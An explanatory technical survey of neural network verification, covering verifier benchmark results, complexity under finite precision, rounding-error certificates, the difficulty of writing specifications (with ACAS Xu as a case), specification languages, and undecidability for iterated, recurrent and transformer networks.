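Half of the tools gave a non-negligible number of wrong verdicts. Most of these were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not let a fault through. PeSCo's ten errors did let faults through, and all of them concerned networks that encode logical formulas, much like the ones in the NP-hardness proof. ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts of the tools that made no mistakes. All the researchers behind the benchmark also work on ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified and published the tasks and results.

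The tools solved 42% of the tasks about single layers on average, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In one category, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks, and ten of those involved networks with layers four nodes wide. Real-number verifiers can handle some robustness properties for networks with more than a million neurons.

Giving the tools source code for the mathematical functions almost eliminated the wrong verdicts of CBMC and Pinaka on tasks that use these functions, but most of the verdicts that CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave on those tasks were wrong.

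The benchmark has been more successful at finding faults in the verifiers. Older versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong verdicts, which the developers traced to a mistake in an unrelated part of the tool that they had not noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114.

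### What finite precision does to the theory

Rounding makes the theory simpler in one respect. A 32-bit number has 2³² possible bit patterns, so a network that takes n such numbers has at most 2³²ⁿ possible inputs. Once the code is fixed, trying every input decides any verification question about it, as Melo and colleagues noted for inputs of limited length. This works for any activation function, as long as a program can check the specification for each input and output.

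Exhaustive testing is practical for a network with one input. Several networks in NeuroCodeBench approximate a curve between −2 and 3, an interval that contains about 2.15 billion 32-bit numbers, and the researchers checked every number. Two unrestricted inputs allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take 585 years to check at a billion runs per second. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and therefore up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations.

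#### Why the problem remains NP-complete

Enumeration shows that the problem is decidable, but not how hard it is. For linear specifications it remains NP-complete, which Alsmann and colleagues prove by slightly modifying the proof for real numbers.

Membership in NP is easier to show at fixed precision, because every input is a short list of bits. The unsafe input can then serve as the certificate instead of the activation pattern, and checking it takes a single run of the network.

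The problem also remains NP-hard, because rounding doesn't affect the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. These networks can be built from simple constants such as 0, ½ and 1, and their sums never exceed the number of clauses, so any format with enough digits for those sums represents all the values exactly.

The argument for membership also applies when the code's order of addition is unknown. A counterexample then consists of an unsafe input and an order of operations that produces the fault. Both are short, and one run is still enough to check them.

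#### The PSPACE result

An earlier result seemed to show that finite precision makes verification harder. In 2021, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantised networks, which calculate with numbers of limited width, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It includes all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

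Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the specifications. Henzinger and colleagues used bit-vector logic, which can refer to the individual bits of a number. For example, it can require the last bit of an output to be 0, which a list of linear inequalities cannot do in general.

The theorems in the 2026 paper suggest a slightly more complicated explanation, because richer specifications alone do not raise the complexity either:

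| Number format | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Part of the question: fixed-point, or floating-point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the question: any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact complexity unknown |

The complexity rises only if the specification can refer to bits and the number format is also part of the question. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, but a counterexample might then need millions of bits. The counterexample would no longer be short compared with the question, so the argument for membership in NP no longer holds.

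Deployed networks use formats of at most 64 bits, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on them. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without any asymptotic overhead compared with real-number solvers, but this conclusion concerns worst cases. The NeuroCodeBench results show that, in practice, today's tools for C code are far from matching the real-number verifiers.

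### Carrying a real-number proof over to the code

Those results favour the other approach Cordeiro and colleagues would accept, which is to prove the property for the model and then show that the code stays close enough to it.

#### Following the same order

A verifier that tracks ranges can account for the code's rounding by performing the same operations as the code, in the same order and number format. Its ranges then contain every output that the code can produce, because rounding preserves order: if a is at most b, then a rounded is at most b rounded. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation of this kind is practically sound when the deployed network uses a known, fixed order of operations and precision.

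But the guarantee may no longer hold if the network switches to a faster convolution algorithm or moves to a chip that uses lower-precision numbers. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state explicitly which implementations their results cover. They also warn against proving robustness to a slightly larger input change than necessary and hoping that the extra margin covers the rounding error. Without a proven bound on that error, nobody knows how large the margin has to be.

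#### Bounding the error for every order

Murray gives a bound on the rounding error that holds for any order of addition. For a sum of n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers very close to zero. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If 784 products have absolute values that add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.005.

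For the `tiny` network, the absolute values of the terms 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 add up to about 2²⁵, so the error bound is about 6. The bound holds for all three orders, but it is far too loose to show that the output is close to 1.

Murray builds these bounds into a robustness certificate. The certifier looks at the margin, which is the score of the chosen category minus the score of a rival. It also uses a constant L that limits how fast the exact margin can change as the input changes. Over the real numbers, the rival cannot win within a distance ε if the margin is greater than L × ε. For the running code, the argument takes three steps:

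1. At the original input, the exact margin is at least the computed margin minus an error bound E₁.
2. At any input within distance ε, the exact margin is lower than that by at most L × ε.
3. At that nearby input, the computed margin is lower than the exact margin by at most an error bound E₂.

The running network therefore keeps its answer if the computed margin is greater than L × ε + E₁ + E₂ for every rival. Suppose the margin is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3. The real-number check passes because the margin exceeds L × ε by 0.2, and the certificate also covers the code if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.2. A separate check ensures that no value becomes too large for the format.

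#### The price

The stricter check certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured the loss on six networks, and also tried to reduce it by running each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment to see how large the errors really were. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified:

| Data set | Real numbers | 32-bit code | 32-bit code, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
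| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is modest except on CIFAR-10. The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point, so network size does not explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10. The error bounds grow with the size of the input, while the allowance L × ε grows with the size of the permitted change. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

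The amount of verified accuracy lost by accounting for rounding also depends on the method. ERAN, a range-tracking verifier, adds an allowance for rounding to every product, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray tested ERAN on the five image networks with settings that favoured it by underestimating the rounding. ERAN kept nearly all of its verified accuracy on MNIST, but only between 1.3% and 70% of it on the other four.

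Murray's method loses no certifications with 64-bit numbers, but it certifies no inputs with 16-bit numbers. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats to save time and power. The theory also does not cover activation functions that introduce their own rounding, such as sigmoid, or yet model the merged operations and special hardware that many deployed systems use. A proof assistant has checked the theorems, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program that has not been proved correct, so there is still a small gap between the theory and its implementation.

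#### Removing the rounding

Developers can also change the network so that the order of operations no longer matters. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, provided no sum overflows. With 8-bit weights and inputs, the sum of 784 products has a magnitude of at most about 12.8 million, which fits easily into a 32-bit integer. Jia and Rinard suggest quantising networks along these lines so that the verifier and the code compute exactly the same results. The network then has to stay accurate with much coarser numbers, and the verifier needs methods for whole numbers, such as integer programming.

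Teams that want to keep floating-point numbers can use libraries that always perform operations in the same order. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations up to a set tolerance, notes that such libraries slow the network down and take considerable engineering work.

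## The view that the missing specification is the main obstacle

Proofs about the exact model and proofs about the running code both need a precondition and a postcondition. For many tasks people give to neural networks, nobody knows how to write these conditions.

### Leucker's argument

Leucker argued in 2020 that machine learning is popular because it works on tasks that have no formal specification. If engineers could define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, they could program that definition and would not need training data. Traditional verification checks a system against its specification, so for these tasks it has nothing to check against.

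In a 2022 talk, Leucker repeated that people typically demand validation rather than verification. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, while validation establishes whether it is the system people need. Formal methods still have a role in validation, because formal evidence that a system is the right one requires formalising informal requirements. Leucker's example is a technique for checking chosen properties of a recurrent network, which can help people judge whether it has learned the right thing.

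Albarghouthi makes a similar point about functional correctness, which means that a program computes exactly the intended mathematical function. Turing could prove this for the factorial routine because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi calls functional correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning because tasks such as recognising cats and translating English into Hindi have no such definition. Labelled examples can't replace one because they specify the right answer only for the inputs they include.

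The lack of a specification is a separate problem from undecidability. Even if a machine could instantly answer every precise question about every program, including the questions Turing proved undecidable, the owner of a cat classifier would still need a precise question to give the machine, and "does this network recognise cats correctly?" is not precise enough. A cat classifier without activation functions would be a single linear formula and very easy to verify, but it would still have no complete specification. Conversely, "never returns more than 100" is precise, but no algorithm can check it for all programs.

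### Properties that people can state

Albarghouthi's reply is that people can often state some properties a network should have, even when they cannot define its whole task. Robustness is the best known. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, collect many others, including these:

- **Semantic invariance:** A network that detects cars should give the same answer when the car moves to another part of the image or appears larger.
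- **Monotonicity:** Raising an applicant's income should never turn a loan approval into a rejection.
- **Individual fairness:** Similar applicants should get similar decisions.
- **Demographic parity:** The probability of approval should be the same in every group. This refers to a whole population, so its specification must include a probability distribution over applicants.

Equivalence is useful when engineers want to replace a network f with a smaller network g. Albarghouthi points out that the two networks are very unlikely to agree on every possible image. A more realistic specification starts from a finite set of images. For any image in the set, and any two slightly brighter or darker versions of it, f must give one version the same label that g gives the other.

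Like robustness, all of these properties except equivalence only restrict how the output may differ between inputs or groups. A network that rejects every loan application is therefore monotone, and fair by both definitions above. Equivalence does require particular answers, but these include the old network's mistakes.

### ACAS Xu, a network with real requirements

Engineers can say much more about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses its advice from a table of scores. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), this table is too large for current avionics, so the developers trained a network to approximate it. The table takes up more than 2 GB, and the networks that can replace it take up less than 3 MB. Leucker's explanation doesn't fit this case, because the developers already had a precise description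 of what they wanted to approximate and used machine learning to save memory.

The system describes an encounter with seven values. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, select one of 45 networks. The other five are the inputs to that network:

- the distance to the intruding aircraft
- the angle at which the intruder appears, relative to the aircraft's own heading
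- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) calls these networks the most widely used reference implementation in the literature.

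Property 3 in the original list concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition has five parts:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (about 178 degrees), so the two aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.
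- The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another 60 seconds.

This safety requirement is real but very narrow. At a combined speed of about 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. The property does not cover the same encounter ten seconds earlier, when a turn would help much more, and it accepts a turn in either direction. Other properties cover other situations. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties in total, but the original list has ten, six of which apply to only one network each. Albarghouthi, one of several researchers who consider specification harder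 than verification, notes that even an expert on collision avoidance might miss some cases.

The requirements can also be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A verifier found violations in 35 networks, but this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The attempted proof worked as validation in Leucker's sense, since it showed that the written requirement wasn't what people wanted.

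The table itself would not be a sufficient specification. A computer could check that the network agrees with the table at every entry, but this would not cover the situations between entries or prove that the aircraft stay apart. The 2018 paper reports that the network performed as well as the table in simulations. However, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found the network unsafe using closed-loop verification, which examines the network together with the movement of the aircraft that follow its advice. The requirement that the aircraft never collide applies to a whole series of advisories, and none of the ten properties expresses it.

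### From vectors to the world

A specification for an image classifier must also define which images it covers. Most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, as Albarghouthi points out, and how a network labels them doesn't matter. Researchers use the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will actually receive. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, so most specifications replace it with a small region around each training example.

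If each of the 784 pixels in 60,000 training images of handwritten digits can vary by up to 0.1, the resulting regions together fill less than one part in 10^543 of the space of possible images. The problem is that nobody can calculate how many of the digits people will write next year fall inside these regions. Their small volume is not itself a problem, because real digits also fill only a tiny part of the space. Allowing every possible image is no better, because the verifier then finds counterexamples that look nothing like a real photograph.

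Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for a related problem. Verifiers prove statements about vectors, but people want statements about the world. Ordinary code converts a situation into a vector before the network runs, and converts the output back into a decision afterwards. A complete proof therefore needs three steps, which for ACAS Xu would be:

1. The network has a certain property, stated in terms of its input and output vectors.
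2. Any network with this property, combined with the conversion code, has a corresponding property about feet, angles and advisories.
3. Any aircraft system that contains such a component meets its own requirement, for example that the aircraft stay apart.

Neural network verifiers carry out only step 1. Even a simple conversion can cause mistakes in step 2. The conversion code for the ACAS Xu networks subtracts about 19,791 from a distance in feet and divides the result by 60,261, so 1,500 feet becomes about −0.3035. If an engineer forgot this and wrote 1,500 into the specification, the verifier's answer would be formally correct but useless, because it would apply to an intruder about 90 million feet away, more than twice the diameter of the Earth.

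Some vectors also have no meaning in the world. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. A specification can list both values, but ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations, and each additional case requires more computation to verify. Most specifications therefore allow any number from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range still covers both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to any actual input.

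Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system when the network's own task is too hard to define. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement could be that the distance to every obstacle stays above a fixed minimum whenever the car is moving. This avoids defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. But it doesn't produce a specification for the network, because missing a pedestrian in one frame may be harmless if the network detects them in the next. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on the network's inputs from such requirements, but describe these only as guidance on where to search for counterexamples.

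Another approach is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this for a taxiing aircraft. One network generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. A second network steers the aircraft from that image. Verifiers treat the pair as a single network with four inputs, so the specification can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that these resemble what the real camera would record.

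### Specification languages

Most verifiers read specifications in a format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the verifier tries to find an input that matches the description. For property 3, the file therefore has to contain the opposite of the postcondition, namely that "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score. In the current version of the format, the lines for the distance and the scores look like this:

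```
(assert (>= X[0] -0.30353))  ; at least 1,500 feet
(assert (<= X[0] -0.29855))  ; at most 1,800 feet
(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the property holds.

Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input vector and one output vector. It also had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. Specifications were often very long. Cordeiro and colleagues mention that specifying the robustness of an image classifier takes a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical definition fits on one.

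Some researchers had to change their networks to fit the format. The taxiing benchmark compares the network's output with a linear function of its input. The format could not express this comparison, so the benchmark's designers added layers that pass the input through and compute the function. A benchmark about electricity grids needed sines and cosines to check the laws of power flow, and its designers built those into the network too. In both cases, the network that the verifiers checked included part of the specification.

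*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a major revision of the standard in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the revision's theoretical foundations, including a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each file means. A specification can now refer to several networks, several copies of the same network, and values in hidden layers. Specifying monotonicity, for instance, requires two copies of one network with different inputs.

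The new version also makes authors choose a number format. If they choose `real`, they explicitly allow the verifier to ignore rounding and accept that the result may not hold for the running code. Version 1.0 files left this assumption unstated.

Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format. Verifiers could handle most of these files, and used version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support.

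VNN-LIB 2.0 can still only express queries about whether some input satisfies a list of conditions. It cannot directly express a property that combines "there is" with "for every", such as the existence of a patch that triggers a backdoor in every image. Its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the electricity benchmark would still need its sines and cosines built into the network.

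CAISAR and Vehicle let people write specifications at a higher level and then translate them for the verifiers:

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks in one specification | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "For every" written directly | no | no | yes | yes |
| Link to a data set | no | no | yes | yes |
| Conversion between world and vectors | no | no | no | yes |

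CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for program verification. Its main strength is the number of tools it works with. According to OCaml's *package caisar*, a June 2023 release added two neural network verifiers and a testing tool. But CAISAR's types cannot record the size of an input, so it may not catch a vector of the wrong length in advance.

Vehicle does check sizes in advance, and it is the only one of these languages that addresses the embedding gap. An engineer can write property 3 in feet and radians, add the conversion formulas, and let Vehicle produce the query with the rescaled numbers. Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a training objective, or pass the proved property to the proof assistant Agda for use in a proof about the larger system. But it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

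None of these languages can define a cat. A proposed language, NeSAL, would let a specification use a second trained network in place of the missing definition. Cordeiro and colleagues note that NeSAL has no implementation, and any proof would be only as reliable as the second network.

### Is ordinary software any different?

Specifications for ordinary software are usually partial too. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe a competition with 36,402 verification tasks for C programs but only six specifications. Typical ones are memory safety and the absence of arithmetic overflow. Another requires that the program never reach a particular function call, which programmers can use to add their own checks. A C program can satisfy all of these and still calculate the wrong tax.

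A partial specification is therefore no reason to dismiss network verification, but the comparison with conventional software has limits. A memory error is almost always a mistake, whatever the program is for. The code of a feedforward network avoids such errors for nearly any choice of weights, so proving their absence reveals little about what the network has learned. Robustness is the closest to a general requirement for classifiers, but violating it isn't always a mistake. If an image of a 1 gradually changes into a 7, the label has to switch somewhere, and two almost identical images on either side of that point will get different labels.

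Programmers can also often extend a partial specification until it is complete. For a sorting function, it is enough to require that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Nobody knows a list of properties that would form a complete specification for recognising cats.

This difference comes from the task and has little to do with neural networks. A handwritten cat detector would also lack a complete specification, while Bollig's maximum network has one. Seshia and colleagues expect traditional complete specifications to work for networks that learn to sort. Leucker's argument is therefore strongest for perception and language, and weaker when a network replaces a calculation that people can already define. The 2026 competition included several such networks, including some that predict where a database stores a record. But competition benchmarks must include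 something to verify, so they cannot show how common these networks are in practice.

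## Whether the network is run once or repeatedly

Even with a precise specification, the number of times the network runs affects whether an algorithm can always check it. An image classifier usually handles each picture separately. A collision-avoidance network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and the next advice depends on where the aircraft ended up. The simplest model of such a system is an iterated network, whose output becomes its own next input:

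```
while not unsafe(x):
    x = network(x)
```

Here `unsafe` checks a few linear inequalities and `network` is a ReLU network, so neither contains a loop of its own. The program halts exactly when the network eventually produces an unsafe output, so deciding safety means deciding whether the program halts. That could still be easy if such programs were too simple to simulate other programs.

A single run of a network has a fixed number of steps, and the difficulty is finding the right input. Sälzer and Lange point out that in ordinary programs with stored state, the difficulty of reachability comes from the length of the path to a state. Running a network in a loop combines both difficulties.

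### Storing a tape in one number

The halting problem concerns Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A network has a fixed number of nodes, so to simulate such a machine it must store the whole tape in the values of those nodes. Jordan Pollack had built a network that does this, using nodes that could multiply their inputs. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* that multiplication is unnecessary, contrary to what many researchers had thought. Their nodes only compute weighted sums and clamp the result to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU nodes can do the same, because clamp(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

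The first version stored only counters. A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used a more efficient encoding for words made of zeros and ones. Each 0 becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits form a fraction in base 4. The word 10 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Simple formulas then do everything a machine needs:

| Operation | Formula | Result for x = 0.8125 |
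|---|---|---|
| Read the first bit | clamp(4x − 2) | clamp(1.25) = 1 |
| Remove the first bit | 4x minus its digit | 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, the word 0 |
| Put a 1 in front | x/4 + 3/4 | 0.953125, the word 110 |
| Check for an empty word | clamp(4x) | 1, so not empty |

In the base-4 encoding, words that start with 0 lie between ¼ and ½, and words that start with 1 lie between ¾ and 1. The formula 4x − 2 rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between these ranges, so reading the first bit doesn't require a jump. With ordinary binary fractions, it would require a jump at ½, which no ReLU network can produce. Two different tapes would also share one number, because 0.0111… in binary equals 0.1.

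### From a tape to a whole machine

A Turing machine's head looks at one cell at a time. The network keeps the cells to the left of the head in one number, nearest cell first, and the cells from the head onwards in another. Suppose the left number is 0.25 (the word 0) and the right number is 0.8125 (the word 10). The machine reads a 1, replaces it with a 0 and moves right:

1. Reading the right number gives clamp(1.25) = 1.
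2. Removing that bit leaves 0.25 on the right.
3. Putting a 0 in front of the left number gives 0.25/4 + 1/4 = 0.3125, the word 00.

A few more nodes hold the machine's current state as zeros and ones. The network computes the result of each of the machine's finitely many rules and uses negative constants to switch off the ones that don't apply. Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which can run any program, has 1,058 nodes and takes about four steps for each step of the machine.

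This restores the classical undecidability. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a chosen node ever reaches the value 1 or whether the network ever settles into a state that no longer changes, because such an algorithm could also be used to decide the halting problem. If every node could only output 0 or 1, both questions would be decidable, since the network would have finitely many states.

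### Inputs that encode no tape

The undecidability proof starts the network on one exact encoding. Verifiers usually check a whole region of inputs, such as every x between 0 and 1, and almost no number in that region encodes a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and neither 0 nor 2 is a permitted digit. The construction does not control what the network does on such inputs, so the network might reach the unsafe region from one of them even if the machine never halts on any tape. A verifier would then correctly report a violation, but we could not tell from that report whether the machine halts.

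This was an obstacle to measuring how hard it is to verify iterated networks. Those proofs require the verifier to search over many possible tapes, and the regions that verifiers accept are convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points.

Adding layers that turn every input into a valid encoding does not solve the problem, because any continuous function from a convex region to the valid encodings must return the same encoding for every input. The valid encodings have gaps between them, and the output of a continuous function cannot jump across a gap.

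Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, detect invalid inputs instead of correcting them. Their network keeps an extra number, the validity flag, which starts at 0. Before the network reads a digit from x, it sets z = 4x and computes

error = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(½ − |z − 2.5|).

The error is 0 if z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, as it does for valid first digits, and is positive otherwise. The flag then becomes the larger of its old value and the error, so it can never decrease. The unsafe region includes only states whose flag is 0.

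For x = 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, z is about 1.33 and the error is 0. For x = 1/8, z is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, so this input can never reach the unsafe region, whatever the rest of the network computes. The number 25/32, which is 0.302 in base 4, passes the first check, but removing its first digit leaves 1/8, which fails the next check.

The flag checks only the digits that the machine reads, so it misses any invalid digits further along the tape. This does no harm, because replacing the unread digits with 1s gives a valid tape on which the machine behaves in the same way.

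### How the cost grows with the number of steps

With the flag in place, a network whose hidden layers have at most four nodes each can simulate any Turing machine when it runs repeatedly. Its four numbers hold the left part of the tape, the machine's state together with the right part, some scratch work, and the flag. Bournez and colleagues use it to show how the difficulty of reachability depends on the limit on the number of runs:

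| Limit on the number of runs | Reachability |
|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

A limit of 1,000,000 runs takes a million marks to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Complexity theorists measure the time and memory a problem requires relative to the length of its input, and the binary version has a much shorter input for the same number of runs.

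With a unary limit, a verifier can write out all the copies of the network as one feedforward network that is not much longer than the question. An activation pattern for all the copies is then a short certificate, as it is for a single run. With a binary limit, this pattern may be exponentially long. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems.

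Without a limit, reachability is still semi-decidable, because a verifier can try one run, then two, then three, until it finds an unsafe output.

A single fixed network is enough for the undecidability result. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, and so can a network that simulates one of them. No algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether such a network will reach the unsafe region. Even estimating the network's lowest output over all inputs and permitted steps, to within any fixed error smaller than ¼, is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases.

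Narrow networks are not necessarily easy to verify. Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one node per layer, but it is NP-complete for networks with at most four nodes per layer, even when they run only once. The case of two nodes per layer is open.

### Neural controllers

The most practical iterated networks are controllers. A control system has a controller, which chooses an action, and a plant, the physical system that the action affects. In each round, the controller N receives the plant's state x and returns a control input u = N(x), and the plant moves to a new state P(x, u). The system is safe if the plant can never reach a bad state from any of a given set of starting states.

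Researchers already knew that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that it is undecidable even for a trivial plant whose new state is simply the control input, P(x, u) = u. Their network simulates a two-counter machine, which has two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide which of these machines halt.

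Here is a very small one:

```
0: add 1 to c0
1: if c1 is 0, go to line 0
2: stop
```

The network receives the current line number and both counters, and returns their next values. It can be written like this:

```
def next_state(line, c0, c1):
    a0 = relu(relu(line + 1) - 2*relu(line))
    a1 = relu(relu(line) - 2*relu(line - 1))
    z  = relu(a1 - c1)
    return line + a0 + a1 - 2*z, c0 + a0, c1
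```

For whole numbers, a0 is 1 on line 0 and 0 elsewhere, and a1 is 1 on line 1 and 0 elsewhere. z is 1 only if the machine is on line 1 and c1 is zero, and it then sends the machine back to line 0. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the machine goes through the states (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on. It never reaches line 2, which is the bad state.

Schilling and Zimmermann give a similar component for every type of instruction. A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights can simulate any two-counter machine, with a single starting state. A network with one hidden layer also works if that layer can be wide enough, because seven runs of it can replace one run of the deeper network.

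They describe the encoding as mainly pedagogical, because Heikki Hyötyniemi had published a similar one for recurrent networks in 1996. But it shows that simplifying the plant is not enough to make the general problem decidable.

For many plants the problem is at least semi-decidable. This holds, for example, when an automaton that reads real numbers as infinite strings of digits can describe the plant, like the automata that Bollig uses for linear real arithmetic. Such plants include those that switch between finitely many linear formulas depending on their state, such as some models of adaptive cruise control. A verifier can then combine the automata for the network and the plant into one for k rounds of control, and check whether any possible starting state leads to a bad state. It does this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a violation.

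### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network stops when its input sequence ends, so it halts on every finite input. Verification can still be undecidable because the inputs may have any length.

Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with a ReLU memory and a sigmoid output, whether the network accepts at least one string. These networks classify strings of letters, and accept a string if the final output is at least ½. This is a basic question to ask about a classifier, since a spam filter that accepts nothing would be useless.

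The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between a few states at random. One of Bollig's examples has two states. The letter α leads to the first state with probability 1/3 and to the second with probability 2/3, and the letter β swaps the two states. If the automaton starts in the first state, the probabilities of being in the first and second states are (1/3, 2/3) after α and (2/3, 1/3) after αβ. If the first state is the accepting one and the threshold is ½, the automaton accepts αβ but not α.

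A recurrent network can store such probabilities, because each new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones. Different letters need different weights, so Bollig gives every letter its own copy of the states. When the network reads a letter, it subtracts 1 from the other letters' copies. Probabilities are never greater than 1, so ReLU turns those copies into 0.

This example is easy to analyse because only four different acceptance probabilities occur. Other automata produce infinitely many, and earlier work had proved that no algorithm can tell, for every automaton, whether some string reaches the threshold. Bollig concludes that most non-trivial verification tasks for recurrent networks will also be undecidable, so researchers need suitable restrictions or approximations.

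### Language models

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from the earlier text. When such a model writes an answer, it runs in a loop. Each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so the text serves as the loop's memory.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers without this loop are limited to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. If they can generate unlimited intermediate text, transformers can simulate any Turing machine under suitable assumptions.

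*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one way to do this. The transformer logs each machine step as one token, which records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To read a cell, the transformer computes the head's position from the recorded moves and looks up the last symbol written there, so it doesn't have to store the whole tape in a single number.

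The results differ in what they assume about the precision of the numbers and the length of the text:

| Transformer | Precision | Text | What it can simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof, by Pérez and colleagues (2021) | Unlimited | Unlimited | Any Turing machine |
| Standard "softmax" attention | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Any Turing machine |
| Low-precision softmax attention | Low | Proportional to t | t steps, if width and depth grow with the logarithm of t |
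| Li and Wang (2025) | Constant | Unlimited | Any Turing machine |

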